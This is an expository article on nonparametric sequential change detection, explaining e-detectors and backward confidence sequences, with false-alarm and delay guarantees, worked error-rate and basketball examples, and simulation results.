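# Nonparametric sequential change detection by Aaditya Ramdas and co-authors: e-detectors and backward confidence sequences

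## The problem of detecting a change in a data stream, and how detectors are judged

Sequential change detection means monitoring data as they arrive and raising an alarm soon after their distribution changes, with few false alarms. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart introduced charts that showed when a manufacturing process had left its usual range. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) lists later uses in power networks, internet traffic, cyber-security and video surveillance. Most of the classical theory requires a probability model of the data. Since 2022 the statistician Aaditya Ramdas and several co-authors have published nonparametric detectors, which do not assume a family of distributions with only a few parameters, such as the normal distributions, which are described by a mean and a variance.

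### A stream, a changepoint and a stopping rule

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) give an example from basketball in *E-detectors*. After each Cleveland Cavaliers game, an observer records the team's points minus its opponent's. The Cavaliers were poor in the 2010–11 season, and the observer wants to use only these numbers to detect as early as possible when the team has become good. A single 20-point win is weak evidence because scores vary widely from game to game. The season average is much stronger evidence but comes months late. So after every game, the observer must either declare a change or wait for another game.

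The observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ follow a distribution P up to $X_\nu$ and another distribution Q from $X_{\nu+1}$ onwards. The changepoint ν is unknown, and it is infinite if no change ever comes. The pre-change class $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all distributions that count as normal before the change. For the Cavaliers, Shin and colleagues let it contain every distribution with an average score difference of at most −1, and they treat an average above +1 as the improvement worth detecting. A detector is a stopping time N, a rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen so far.

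### Measuring false alarms

The usual measure is the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first alarm when no change ever happens. A detector with false-alarm setting α meets its target if

$$\mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[N] \ge 1/\alpha \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P},$$

where the subscript ∞ means that no change occurs. At α = 0.001 the Cavaliers' follower would go at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, which is more than ten regular seasons.

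A stricter criterion is the probability of false alarm, the chance that the detector ever raises an alarm when no change happens. If this probability is at most α, then without a change the detector has probability at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm, so its ARL is infinite. A detector that only meets an ARL target may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

The ARL is an average, so a detector can meet its ARL target and still raise many early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives a rule that amounts to tossing a coin and raising an alarm at the first observation on heads or the seventh on tails. Its ARL is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, exactly the target for α = 1/4, but half the time the false alarm comes at the first observation. A more realistic example is a control chart for normal data with an ARL of 100, a 10% chance of a false alarm at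 the first observation and a stricter threshold afterwards. If the mean has already risen by one standard deviation when monitoring begins, this chart detects the rise at the first observation with probability 0.39, compared with 0.09 for a chart with a constant threshold and the same ARL.

One remedy is to add a bound at every fixed time:

$$\mathbb{P}_{P,\infty}(N \le n) \le \alpha n \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1.$$

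At α = 0.001, this allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 50 observations. Every detector of the e-detector type satisfies the bound automatically. The bound also matters beyond start-up, because meeting an ARL target is by itself weak evidence that a detector can tell normal data from changed data. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the evidence against the pre-change class cannot grow at any positive exponential rate after the change, yet some detector meets the ARL target with a worst-case delay of at most two observations.

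### Measuring delay, and what speed costs

Detection delay is the number of observations between the changepoint and the alarm. It depends on when the change comes and on what the data looked like beforehand, so theorists usually study a worst case. The two standard definitions come from Gary Lorden (1971) and Moshe Pollak (1985):

$$J_L(N) = \sup_{\nu \ge 0}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(N-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\big], \qquad J_P(N) = \sup_{\nu \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[N-\nu \mid N>\nu\big].$$

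Lorden's version assumes the worst changepoint and the least favorable data before it, such as a run of heavy defeats just before the team improves. The plus sign counts an alarm before the change as zero delay. Pollak's version also assumes the worst changepoint but averages over all histories in which no alarm has yet sounded, so it never exceeds Lorden's. By Lorden's measure, the control chart with the risky first observation is worse than the constant threshold, with a delay of about 11.5 observations compared with 10.8.

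Faster detection costs more false alarms because normal data contain chance runs that look like a change. A rule that reacts to a short run after a real change will also react to short runs that mean nothing. For independent observations with known distributions there is an exact limit on the exchange. Wang and Xie give the classical lower bound: as the ARL target 1/α grows, no detector can have a Pollak delay smaller than approximately

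$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D(Q\|P)},$$

where $D(Q\|P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log-likelihood ratio of Q to P when the data come from Q. For normal data with variance one whose mean rises by one, the divergence is 1/2. An ARL of 1,000 then implies a delay of about 14 observations, and an ARL of a million about 28. Halving the size of the shift is much more costly than that, since it quadruples the delay.

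Controlling the probability of false alarm lengthens the delay further, because the total allowance α must be split across infinitely many possible changepoints. Shekhar and Ramdas (2024), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, give the test that starts at observation n a share of $6\alpha/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to α. A test that starts late has a tiny share, so it needs much stronger evidence. In the normal example, a change after 1,000 observations would need evidence about 1.6 million times as strong, and the delay would rise from about 14 observations to about 42. The delay grows with log ν, so its worst case over all changepoints is unbounded. This is the main reason to accept an ARL guarantee and tolerate an occasional false alarm.

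### The classical detectors and what they require

Suppose first that the user knows both densities, $p_0$ before the change and $p_1$ after it. Each observation contributes a likelihood ratio $L_n = p_1(X_n)/p_0(X_n)$, which is above one when the observation fits the changed distribution better. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure of the 1960s update a running statistic from these ratios, starting from $M_0 = 0$:

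$$M_n^{\mathrm{CU}} = L_n \cdot \max\{M_{n-1}^{\mathrm{CU}},\, 1\}, \qquad M_n^{\mathrm{SR}} = L_n \cdot \big(M_{n-1}^{\mathrm{SR}} + 1\big).$$

Both procedures raise an alarm when their statistic reaches a threshold. If the first three likelihood ratios are 0.5, 2 and 3, the CUSUM statistic takes the values 0.5, 2 and 6, while the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic takes the values 0.5, 3 and 12. The third values can also be found by considering each possible starting point for the change. A change just before the first observation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3, one just before the second gives 2 × 3 = 6, and one just before the third gives 3. The CUSUM statistic is the largest of these, 6, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is their sum, 12. The recursions give the same values without storing past data.

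When both densities are known, CUSUM has the smallest Lorden delay of any detector with the same ARL. Wang and Xie show why the delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. If the alarm sounds when the logarithm of the statistic passes a threshold $b$, the ARL grows in proportion to $e^b$, while the delay grows like $b/D(Q\|P)$.

The difficulty is that the user needs $p_0$ and $p_1$ to compute the ratios, and a threshold that gives the intended ARL. Setting the threshold usually means simulating from the pre-change distribution or using a long history of normal data. Generalized likelihood ratio methods relax the first requirement by estimating the post-change parameter from the data. They still assume a parametric family, and their memory and computing time generally grow with the length of the stream unless the user discards old observations.

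Shin and colleagues explain why this approach doesn't suit the Cavaliers' scores. The scores are whole numbers whose mean and variance shift from season to season, so no standard family of distributions fits them well. Nobody has a trustworthy simulator of the team, and its past record varies too much around 2010–11 to calibrate a threshold. In other problems, the likelihood ratio is undefined. For example, the distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 include smooth ones and ones concentrated on a few points, and no common reference measure gives all of them densities.

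Wang and Xie note that users often have plenty of pre-change data, and that a nonparametric detector may do worse than a parametric one when the parametric model is roughly right. The nonparametric methods are meant for streams where no one is confident in such a model.

### E-processes, Ville's inequality and confidence sequences

Without densities, an e-process can take over the role of the likelihood ratio. An e-process for the class $\mathcal{P}$ is a sequence of nonnegative random variables $E_1, E_2, \dots$, each computable from the data so far, such that

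$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_\tau] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and every stopping time } \tau.$$

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the intuition with a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the data come from $\mathcal{P}$. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the gambler cannot expect to gain under any betting strategy or choice of when to quit. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. When one game cannot cover all of $\mathcal{P}$, the gambler plays a separate game against each part of it and reports the smallest fortune.

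For example, suppose the observations lie between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that their mean is at most m. Before each observation X, the gambler picks a number λ between 0 and 1/m, and X multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(X − m). If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most one, whatever the shape of the distribution. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, each observation of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and 21 such observations in a row take it past 1,000.

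Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's work of 1939, turns capital into an error guarantee:

$$\mathbb{P}_P(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

In betting terms, a gambler facing fair odds has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 1,000. To prove the general bound, let τ be the first time the capital reaches 1/α. The expected capital at τ is at least 1/α times the probability of ever reaching 1/α. By definition, the expected capital is also at most one, so this probability is at most α.

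A test of this kind is not yet a good change detector, because a gambler who starts at the first observation tends to lose capital during a long normal stretch and may have almost nothing left to bet when the change comes. An e-detector avoids this by combining e-processes that start at successive times.

For estimation, the corresponding tool is the confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. It is a series of sets $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each computed from the data so far, that all contain the true value θ at once with high probability:

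$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

An analyst may check such an interval as often as desired and stop whenever it looks interesting. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not allow this, because its guarantee covers one sample size fixed in advance. To allow it, the interval must be wider. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a confidence sequence for the mean of normal data with variance one. After 100 observations at α = 0.05, it extends about 0.40 on either side of the sample mean, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary interval.

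E-processes also yield confidence sequences. The analyst runs a betting game against each candidate value of the mean, allowing bets in both directions, and keeps the candidates for which the capital has always stayed below 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever excluding the true mean is at most α.

### Choosing a method: what can the user say about normal data?

The choice between the two tools depends mainly on what the user can specify before monitoring starts. In the partitioned problem, the user can specify what counts as normal, such as a team's average score difference being at most −1. Only a departure from that range should trigger an alarm, so changes within it are ignored. E-detectors suit this problem because the user can bet against a stated class. Shin and colleagues released the method as a preprint in March 2022, and the *New England Journal of Statistics in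 Data Science* published it online in December 2023 and in a 2024 issue.

In the non-partitioned problem, the user knows only that some parameter θ should stay constant, not its normal value or the direction of any change. Confidence sequences suit this case because they estimate θ from the stream, and estimates from different stretches of data should agree if nothing has changed. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023, Shekhar and Ramdas presented a detector that compares a forward confidence sequence with one built backwards from the latest observation. They presented a simpler detector, which uses only forward sequences, at ICML in July 2024.

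Not knowing the normal value makes detection unavoidably harder. A change after a single observation is practically undetectable, because the data look like an unchanged stream from the new distribution. The worst case over all changepoints is therefore no longer a useful measure, and the delay guarantees apply only once there is enough pre-change data to learn from. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, point out a further consequence of limiting the probability of false alarm. The post-change distribution Q also counts as a possible normal state, so on data that follow Q from the start, the detector must have probability at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm. If the same events are possible under Q and the pre-change distribution P, this probability remains above zero when a finite stretch of data from P comes first, so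 the expected delay is infinite.

Since 2023, each method has become less tied to a single version of the problem. The 2024 successor also accepts a stated normal range, and Saha and Ramdas extend e-detectors to the non-partitioned problem by taking the smallest evidence over all candidate no-change distributions. A user who can state the normal range is still better off doing so, because the detector then doesn't have to learn what normal data look like first and can catch a change that was already there when monitoring began.

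## E-detectors: detecting a departure from a stated normal range

An e-detector is a running measure of the evidence that a stream has left a range the user has declared normal. Shin and colleagues build one in five steps:

1. State the pre-change class.
2. Choose a multiplier for each observation that averages at most one while the data are normal.
3. Start a new e-process from these multipliers at every time step.
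4. Combine the e-processes by taking their sum or their maximum.
5. Raise an alarm when the result reaches 1/α.

### The definition and the false-alarm guarantee

Formally, an e-detector for the class $\mathcal{P}$ is a sequence of nonnegative random variables $M_1, M_2, \dots$, each computable from the data so far, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[\tau] \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and every stopping time } \tau.$$

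Unlike an e-process, an e-detector may grow on average while the data are normal, but by no more than one per observation. In betting terms, the gambler receives a new dollar before each observation and bets it against the claim that the data from then on are normal. After τ observations the gambler has put in τ dollars and, if the data are normal, cannot expect to hold more than that.

The guarantee on the ARL follows almost immediately. Let N be the first time that $M_n$ reaches 1/α. If N has a positive probability of being infinite, the ARL is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise

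$$\mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[N] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[M_N] \ge 1/\alpha.$$

The first inequality is the definition with τ = N. The second holds because the statistic is at least 1/α whenever the alarm sounds. The user therefore needs no simulation or large-sample approximation to set the threshold.

### Building an e-detector for an error rate

Suppose a stream records 1 for each error and 0 for each correct result, and an error rate of up to 0.10 is normal. The class $\mathcal{P}$ then contains every process in which the probability of an error, given all earlier observations, never exceeds 0.10. The user needs an increment $L_n$ that satisfies

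$$\mathbb{E}_P[L_n \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

If a rise in the error rate to 0.20 is important to detect, a natural choice of increment is the likelihood ratio of the rate 0.20 to the rate 0.10. It equals 0.2/0.1 = 2 after an error and 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 after a correct result. When the probability of an error is p, the average increment is 8/9 + 10p/9, which is at most one exactly when p is at most 0.10.

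The e-process that starts at observation j is the product $L_j L_{j+1} \cdots L_n$. The e-SR statistic is the sum of these products over all starting times, and the e-CUSUM statistic is the largest of them. Both follow the recursions of the classical procedures, with $L_n$ now standing for the increment. For the results error, error, correct, error, they give:

| Observation | Increment | e-SR | e-CUSUM |
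|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct | 8/9 | 6.22 | 3.56 |
| Error | 2 | 14.44 | 7.11 |

After the fourth observation, the e-processes that started at observations 1, 2, 3 and 4 equal 7.11, 3.56, 1.78 and 2. Their sum is 14.44 and their maximum is 7.11.

To see why the sum is an e-detector, take any stopping time τ. The e-process that starts at observation j contributes to the sum at τ only if τ ≥ j, and the user knows whether τ ≥ j before observation j arrives. Given that τ ≥ j, the expected value of this e-process at τ is at most one, so it adds at most the probability that τ ≥ j to the expected sum. These probabilities, added over all j, equal the expected value of τ, so the expected sum is at most the expected value of τ. The maximum never exceeds the sum, so it is an e-detector too.

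This argument requires the conditional probability of an error, given the earlier results, to be at most 0.10 at every step. The observations need not be independent or share one distribution, so the error rate may drift within that limit and may depend on earlier results. A low long-run rate does not ensure that the condition holds. If errors cluster, so that the chance of an error right after another error is 0.4, the long-run rate can be 0.08 while the stream violates the assumption, and the ARL guarantee no longer applies.

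### Why the sum is usually the better choice

At the threshold 1/α, e-SR and e-CUSUM have the same ARL guarantee. The e-SR sum is never smaller than the e-CUSUM maximum, so e-SR never raises its alarm later. In an extreme case, e-CUSUM is so conservative that it never raises an alarm. If every increment equals one, its statistic stays at one, below the threshold, while the e-SR statistic after n observations is n, so e-SR raises its alarm almost exactly at the target ARL.

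In the error-rate example, the ARL of e-SR is also close to its target when the normal rate is exactly 0.10. The increments then average one, so the ARL equals the expected value of the statistic at the alarm. With α = 0.001, that value is between 1,000 and 2,002, because the error that triggers the alarm at most doubles a number below 1,001.

A user who can simulate normal data, or has a long record of it, can find a lower threshold for e-CUSUM that still meets the ARL target. Otherwise, and especially when the normal data vary over time, Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR with threshold 1/α.

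The same reasoning covers an older method. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed starting a new sequential test at every observation, each with probability at most α of ever rejecting wrongly, and declaring a change as soon as any test rejects. Lorden proved that the ARL is at least 1/α if the data are independent and identically distributed and all the tests are the same apart from their starting times. Shin and colleagues turn each test into an e-process that equals zero until the test rejects and 1/α afterwards. The sum of these e-processes first reaches 1/α exactly when one of the tests rejects, so Lorden's method is an e-detector and needs neither of the two conditions. (Their lemma puts the ARL at "at most 1/α", but this is a slip, since the argument gives at least 1/α.)

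Lorden's method is usually slower than e-SR because one test must reach its threshold on its own. The e-SR statistic is a sum of e-processes, so it can reach 1/α when several with nearby starting times are each still well below it.

### How long detection takes

One of the e-processes starts at the first changed observation, and the alarm comes no later than when this e-process alone reaches 1/α. This limits the delay whatever happened before the change, so the bound holds even for Lorden's worst-case delay.

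Now assume that the observations after the change are independent of the earlier data and of each other, and that all follow the same distribution Q. The logarithm of the new e-process is then a random walk with average step $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log L]$. If this average is positive, the expected number of steps equals the expected height of the walk at the crossing divided by the average step. The height is log(1/α) plus an overshoot, which an inequality of Lorden's from 1970 limits. The result is

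$$J_L(N) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathbb{E}_Q[\log L]} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_Q(\log L)}{(\mathbb{E}_Q[\log L])^2} + 1.$$

If the error rate rises to 0.20, the average step is 0.2 log 2 + 0.8 log(8/9), or about 0.0444. With α = 0.001 the three terms are 155.6, 53.4 and 1, so the mean delay is at most about 210 observations. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) uses a simpler limit on the overshoot when the steps are bounded. In this example the overshoot cannot exceed log 2, which lowers the bound to about 171.

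The bound depends heavily on the tuning. If the error rate rises only to 0.12, the average step becomes 0.12 log 2 + 0.88 log(8/9), or about −0.020. Each e-process then tends to shrink, even though the error rate is above the normal range. The same happens for any new rate below about 0.145. A chance run of errors still triggers an alarm eventually, but the delay grows roughly with the square root of 1/α instead of the logarithm of 1/α.

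### Covering changes of unknown size

The remedy is to run several e-detectors with different tunings and average them. Expectation is linear, so an average with fixed weights is also an e-detector, and the threshold remains 1/α. The user cannot instead take whichever tuning looks best at the time. Suppose one e-detector has the tuning 0.20 and another has the tuning 0.50, which gives increments of 5 after an error and 5/9 after a correct result. The larger increment is 5 after an error and 8/9 otherwise. At an error rate of 0.10 it averages 1.3, which exceeds the limit of 1 that the definition sets at the first observation.

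Averaging modestly increases the delay bound. If the e-detector with the best tuning has a tenth of the weight, it must reach 10/α instead of 1/α to trigger the alarm by itself. In the example, this adds log(10)/0.0444, or about 52 observations, to the bound.

Shin and colleagues choose the tunings and weights to cover a whole range of possible changes. Let $L^{(\lambda)}$ be the increment with tuning λ, and define

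$$D(Q\|\mathcal{P}) = \max_\lambda \mathbb{E}_Q[\log L^{(\lambda)}],$$

the fastest average growth that any tuning could achieve against Q. For increments of a suitable exponential form, which include the likelihood ratios above, the worst mean delay of the mixture is at most

$$\frac{g_\alpha}{D(Q\|\mathcal{P})} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_Q(\log L^{(\lambda^*)})}{D(Q\|\mathcal{P})^2} + 1,$$

where λ* is the best tuning and $g_\alpha$ is slightly larger than log(1/α) when α is very small. This bound again assumes independent and identically distributed data after the change. Its leading term is of order $\log(1/\alpha)/D(Q\|\mathcal{P})$.

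For error rates between 0.12 and 0.50, their formula gives a $g_\alpha$ of at most about 12.1 at α = 0.001, compared with log(1,000) ≈ 6.9. The delay bound for a rise to 0.20 is then about 326 observations, compared with 210 for a user who knew the new rate in advance. Each update takes time proportional to the number of tunings, which does not grow as more observations arrive.

If a user cannot name the smallest change worth detecting, the mixture can add tunings for smaller and smaller changes as monitoring continues. The ARL guarantee still holds, and the number of tunings grows only logarithmically with the number of observations.

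Small changes are still hard to detect with mixtures. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.12, D is about 0.0021, and log(1,000)/D is about 3,290 observations. A perfectly tuned e-SR detector has an ARL of at most about 1,200 when the normal rate is 0.10, so an alarm at α = 0.001 is weak evidence of such a small change.

### How close e-detectors come to the best possible delay

Shin and colleagues matched the rate of the classical lower bound in parametric problems, but that bound assumes a single known pre-change distribution. Ram and Ramdas extend it to any pre-change class. If the data are independent and identically distributed before and after the change, every family of detectors that meets the ARL target satisfies

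$$\liminf_{\alpha \to 0} \frac{J_P(N_\alpha)}{\log(1/\alpha)} \ge \frac{1}{\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} D(Q\|P)}.$$

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the normal distribution that is hardest to tell apart from it.

Their proof divides time into blocks slightly shorter than the claimed delay. Because the ARL is at least 1/α, some block has a chance of a false alarm, given none before it, of at most α times the block's length. If the change comes at the start of this block, it can raise the chance of an alarm only by as much as the likelihood ratio between Q and the normal distribution allows. This ratio almost always stays too small in so short a block to offset the factor α, so the detector very probably raises no alarm before the block ends.

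Ram and Ramdas also show that an e-detector attains this limit for observations between 0 and 1 whose normal mean is at most m. The detector is an e-SR mixture with increments $1 + \lambda(X/m - 1)$, where λ ranges over a dense set of values between 0 and 1, such as the fractions whose denominators are powers of two. For every fixed Q with a mean above m, the ratio of its delay to the lower bound tends to one as α goes to zero. The convergence is uniform only over distributions whose means exceed m by at least a fixed gap. The result does not show how good e-detectors are for the dependent, drifting streams that the ARL guarantee covers.

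E-detectors do exclude some rules that meet an ARL target. Ramdas proves that a detector comes from an e-detector with threshold 1/α exactly when

$$\mathbb{P}_{P,\infty}(N \le \sigma) \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P,\infty}[\sigma] \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and every stopping time } \sigma.$$

This extends the fixed-time bound to monitoring periods whose length depends on the data. If an analyst decides during monitoring when to stop, and the period averages 50 observations, the chance of a false alarm within it is at most 5% at α = 0.001. The excluded rules all violate this inequality, typically by allowing more early false alarms in return for a faster start.

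Ramdas also defines weak e-detectors, which satisfy the e-detector inequality only at the times they first cross a threshold. Weak e-detectors can represent every rule that meets an ARL target. But the average of two weak e-detectors may fail to control the ARL, so they are poorly suited to mixtures.

The extension by Saha and Ramdas, which needs no stated normal range, adds little delay if the change comes late enough. For sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², the delay after the mean shifts by δ is at most about 2σ² log(1/α)/δ². This is also the leading term for normal data when the user knows the starting mean. The bound holds when α is small and the number of observations before the change is much larger than log(1/α), but the logarithm of that number is much smaller than log(1/α).

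### Results on basketball scores and simulated data

For the Cleveland Cavaliers, Shin and colleagues assume that no point difference exceeds 80 and rescale the differences from [−80, 80] to [0, 1]. The normal ceiling of −1 becomes 0.494, and the two-point gap between normal play and a clear improvement becomes 0.0125. To choose the tunings, they replace the betting increment with a slightly smaller one whose average growth depends only on the mean and variance of Q. They use a mixture of 190 components and set α to 0.001.

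Both statistics stayed fairly level over the first four seasons and rose rapidly after the start of the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first back with the team. The e-SR alarm came on March 10, 2015, and the e-CUSUM alarm on February 6, 2016. Using the same threshold for both can make e-CUSUM much slower to detect a change, in this case by about eleven months.

A second analysis used only wins and losses, with a normal winning probability of at most 0.49 and an improved one between 0.51 and 0.90, and needed 69 components. Both procedures raised alarms during the 2014–15 season. James's return makes a real change plausible, but nobody knows the exact changepoint, so neither analysis measures a detection delay.

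A simulation provides that measurement in a simpler setting. The data were independent zeros and ones, and the probability of a one rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 observations. The ARL target was 500. Shin and colleagues ran each setting 5,000 times and stopped every run at 1,000 observations, which cut short the longest delays. They compared e-SR and e-CUSUM with a generalized likelihood ratio procedure and with an "oracle" CUSUM that was given the new probability. They used the general threshold 1/α for e-SR and calibrated the other methods' thresholds by simulation to give an ARL of exactly 500.

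Across the four methods, the largest average delay over the six changepoints ranged from 91.3 observations for the oracle CUSUM to 123.7 for the generalized likelihood ratio procedure. The figure for e-SR lies between these two, even though e-SR had neither a calibrated threshold nor knowledge of the new probability. For changes close to observation 500, e-SR was faster on average than the oracle. Shin and colleagues suggest this is because e-SR adds up its e-processes while the other methods take a maximum. In most settings e-SR also had the smallest share of runs with an alarm before the change.

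The simulation also shows that the delay formulas can be loose at moderate ARL targets. For this change D is about 0.020, so at an ARL of 500 the formula log(500)/D gives about 309 observations, more than three times the oracle's worst delay. The formula describes how the delay grows as α becomes very small.

### Other normal ranges and available software

The same construction works for any pre-change class that has a useful e-process. Examples listed by Shin and colleagues include distributions symmetric around zero, pairs of streams with the same distribution, pairs of independent variables, and heavy-tailed data of which an adversary may corrupt a small fraction. Some classes have no useful increment, such as the log-concave densities (those whose logarithm is concave, like the normal density). This class still has an e-process, and therefore an e-detector, but the simple recursions no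 longer apply and each update may take time proportional to the number of observations so far.

The direction of the change can also matter. It is feasible to detect that two independent variables have become dependent, but Shin and colleagues know of no powerful method for detecting a change from dependence to independence.

Shin (2024) provides an open-source R package, *stcpR6*, for the simpler classes. It handles single streams of sub-Gaussian, binary or bounded observations, including the error-rate example and the Cavaliers' scores.

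## Backward confidence sequences: detecting a change from an unknown starting point

If a user cannot state a normal range for a quantity θ, such as a mean, they must learn its normal value θ₀ from the same stream in which θ may change to another value θ₁. Shekhar and Ramdas proposed three detectors that do this with confidence sequences. The detectors differ in which stretches of data they compare.

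### A single forward sequence

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection via Backward Confidence Sequences*, start with the simplest of the three. The user builds one confidence sequence $C_1, C_2, \dots$ from the first observation onwards and raises an alarm as soon as its sets have no point in common. If nothing changes, all the sets contain θ₀ simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

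The weakness is the delay. After a change, the sets follow the average of all the data, and the old observations dilute the new ones. At time t > ν this average has the expected value

$$\frac{\nu}{t}\,\theta_0 + \frac{t-\nu}{t}\,\theta_1.$$

If a mean rises from 0 to 0.4 after 10,000 observations, the next 1,000 observations move the expected average only to about 0.036.

Let Δ be the distance between θ₀ and θ₁, and let w(t) be an upper limit on the width of $C_t$, measured from end to end. With probability at least 1 − α, the alarm comes no later than the first t at which

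$$w(t) + w(\nu) \le \frac{t-\nu}{t}\,\Delta,$$

because $C_t$ and $C_\nu$ are then too narrow to bridge the gap between the values they contain. For most confidence sequences, w(t) shrinks roughly like $c/\sqrt{t}$ for some constant c. If the change comes late, t is close to ν, the left side is about $2c/\sqrt{\nu}$, and the delay is about $2c\sqrt{\nu}/\Delta$. A long normal history thus makes this detector slower. There is also no finite bound on its mean delay, since the bound above can fail with probability up to α.

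### Building a sequence backwards from the latest observation

The main detector in the 2023 paper avoids the dilution by also processing the data in reverse. A backward confidence sequence at time n is an ordinary confidence sequence computed from $X_n, X_{n-1}, \dots, X_1$. Its set $B_t^{(n)}$ uses only $X_t, \dots, X_n$. After a change, the sets for large t use only post-change data.

At each time n, the user does the following:

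1. Update the forward sequence with $X_n$ and take the intersection of all its sets so far.
2. Build a new backward sequence from $X_n$ back to $X_1$ and take the intersection of its sets.
3. Raise an alarm if the two intersections have no point in common. Otherwise, discard the backward sequence and wait for the next observation.

The parameter θ can be anything that has a confidence sequence, including a covariance matrix or an entire distribution function. If θ is the distribution function, the detector can find changes that leave the mean unchanged.

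### Why false alarms are rare

If there is no change, a false alarm at time n means that the forward sequence or the nth backward sequence has missed θ₀. By time n the user has built one forward sequence and n backward sequences, and each misses θ₀ with probability at most α. Adding up these probabilities gives a bound on the alarm time N:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(N \le n) \le (n+1)\alpha.$$

The ARL is the sum of the probabilities that N exceeds n, over all n. When 1/α is a whole number,

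$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[N] \ge \sum_{n=1}^{1/\alpha-1}\big(1-(n+1)\alpha\big) = \frac{1}{2\alpha}-\frac{3}{2}+\alpha.$$

Shekhar and Ramdas state the bound as 1/(2α) − 3/2 and round it to 1/(2α) in their introduction. At α = 0.001 the bound is about 498, so a user who wants a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 must set α to about 0.0005. The bound is about half of 1/α because it is derived from a union bound, which allows the alarm time to be spread evenly over the first 1/α observations, with an average of about 1/(2α).

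### How long detection takes

Let u be the smallest number of new observations for which

$$w(u) + w(\nu) < \Delta.$$

Suppose the forward set at the changepoint still contains θ₀, and the data after the change are divided into blocks of u observations. At the end of each block, the newest backward sequence includes a set based on that block alone. If this set contains θ₁, it cannot overlap the forward set, so the detector raises an alarm. The two sets cannot overlap because a shared point would mean that θ₀ and θ₁ are less than Δ apart. A block can therefore pass without an alarm only if its set misses θ₁, which has probability at most α.

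Different blocks use different data, so for independent observations the chance of getting through k blocks is at most $\alpha^k$. The mean delay, given that the forward set was right, is at most

$$u\,(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \cdots) = \frac{u}{1-\alpha}.$$

For α below 0.5, the published theorem gives the bound 3u/(1 − α), but its proof gives the smaller bound, so the factor of 3 is unnecessary.

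The result requires independent observations and enough data before the change to make w(ν) smaller than Δ, so it does not apply to a stream that had already changed at the first observation. The bound applies only to runs in which the forward confidence sequence contains the true value at every time up to the changepoint, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

For normal data with variance one, Shekhar and Ramdas use an interval centered on the sample mean with total width

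$$w(t) = 3.4\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}.$$

For a shift of 0.4 and α = 0.001, this formula gives the following delay bounds:

| Observations before the change | Forward-only detector | Backward detector (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 61,500 | 49,100 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,130 |
| 1,000,000 | 54,000 | 660 |

The bounds are very large at 800 because w(800) is about 0.354, which leaves only 0.046 for the width of the backward set. More history helps the backward detector throughout but eventually hurts the forward-only detector. But the forward-only detector is guaranteed to have at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the backward detector may raise one about every 500 observations.

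### A worked example with a known starting mean

If the user knows θ₀, the forward set contains only θ₀, and the detector raises an alarm when a backward interval excludes it. The delay bound no longer depends on a long pre-change history or on the forward sequence containing θ₀, and it holds even for Lorden's worst-case delay.

For a shift of 0.4 and α = 0.001, w(t) falls below 0.4 at t = 624, so the published bound is 3 × 624/0.999, or about 1,870 observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.4²/2 = 0.08. At the guaranteed ARL of about 500, the leading term of Lorden's asymptotic lower bound is therefore log(500)/0.08, or about 78, and the published bound is about 24 times as large.

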